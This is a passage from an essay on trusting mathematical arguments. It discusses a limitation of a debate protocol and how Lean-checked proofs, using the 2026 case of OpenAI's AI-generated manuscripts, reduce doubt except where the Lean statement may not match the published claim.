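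The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose an honest Alice has only a fragile argument, in which any small error would be fatal. Bob can doubt its conclusion by doubting each subclaim a little, and the judge can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable when the subclaims are matters of imprecise human judgment, since people should be wary of arguments that need many such judgments to be exactly right. The problem is more serious in mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a proof, so they suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims. An error in the main theorem of an earlier version of their own paper shows why such checking is valuable. Three researchers who later joined as authors traced the error to the original definition of stability and corrected the definition.

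### Proofs that a computer has checked

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, along with Lean versions of many of the proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without one could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

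The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The sign error left a result unsupported but did not show that it was false. Someone who already doubted the result might have spent days checking the paper's assumptions when the mistake was in the calculation.

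A Lean proof rules out most of these possibilities. Unlike Schechter's long-distance reasoner, a reader with a checked proof has little reason to suspect an unnoticed slip, because a computer doesn't make errors of inattention. She still needs to know that the proof is complete, because Lean allows authors to write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved. OpenAI published ten earlier results with Lean proofs in August, and Quartz (2026) reports that those proofs contained no such gaps.

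What remains is the relation between the claim in the manuscript and the statement in Lean. In terms of the uncertainty bound:

u(claim) ≤ u(the Lean statement means the same as the claim) + u(the checker and its axioms are sound)

Suppose a mathematician gives a published claim a 10% chance of being true, but is 99.9% sure that the checker and the axioms are sound. Her doubt about the claim is 90%, so at least 89.9 percentage points of it must come from doubt that the Lean statement means what the manuscript claims. Unless she has a good reason to suspect such a mismatch, she should give up her doubt about the claim.

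A mismatch between a claim and its Lean translation can be easy to miss. If someone writes a theorem about numbers that are both greater and less than 10, Lean will accept a proof of almost anything about them, because no such numbers exist. Lean's definitions can also differ from ordinary usage, as with subtraction of natural numbers, where 3 − 5 is 0. A proof could be correct in every step and still establish something other than what its author intended, so whoever translates the claim has considerable responsibility. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model produced the arguments for the August results, while staff helped to write them in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

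Someone who doubts a theorem checked in Lean can read its statement instead of its proof, which is usually much longer. She still has to understand every definition the statement uses and compare each of its conditions with the published claim. If the Lean version includes a condition that the manuscript leaves out, the computer has verified a narrower theorem, and she can accept the proof while still doubting the published claim.
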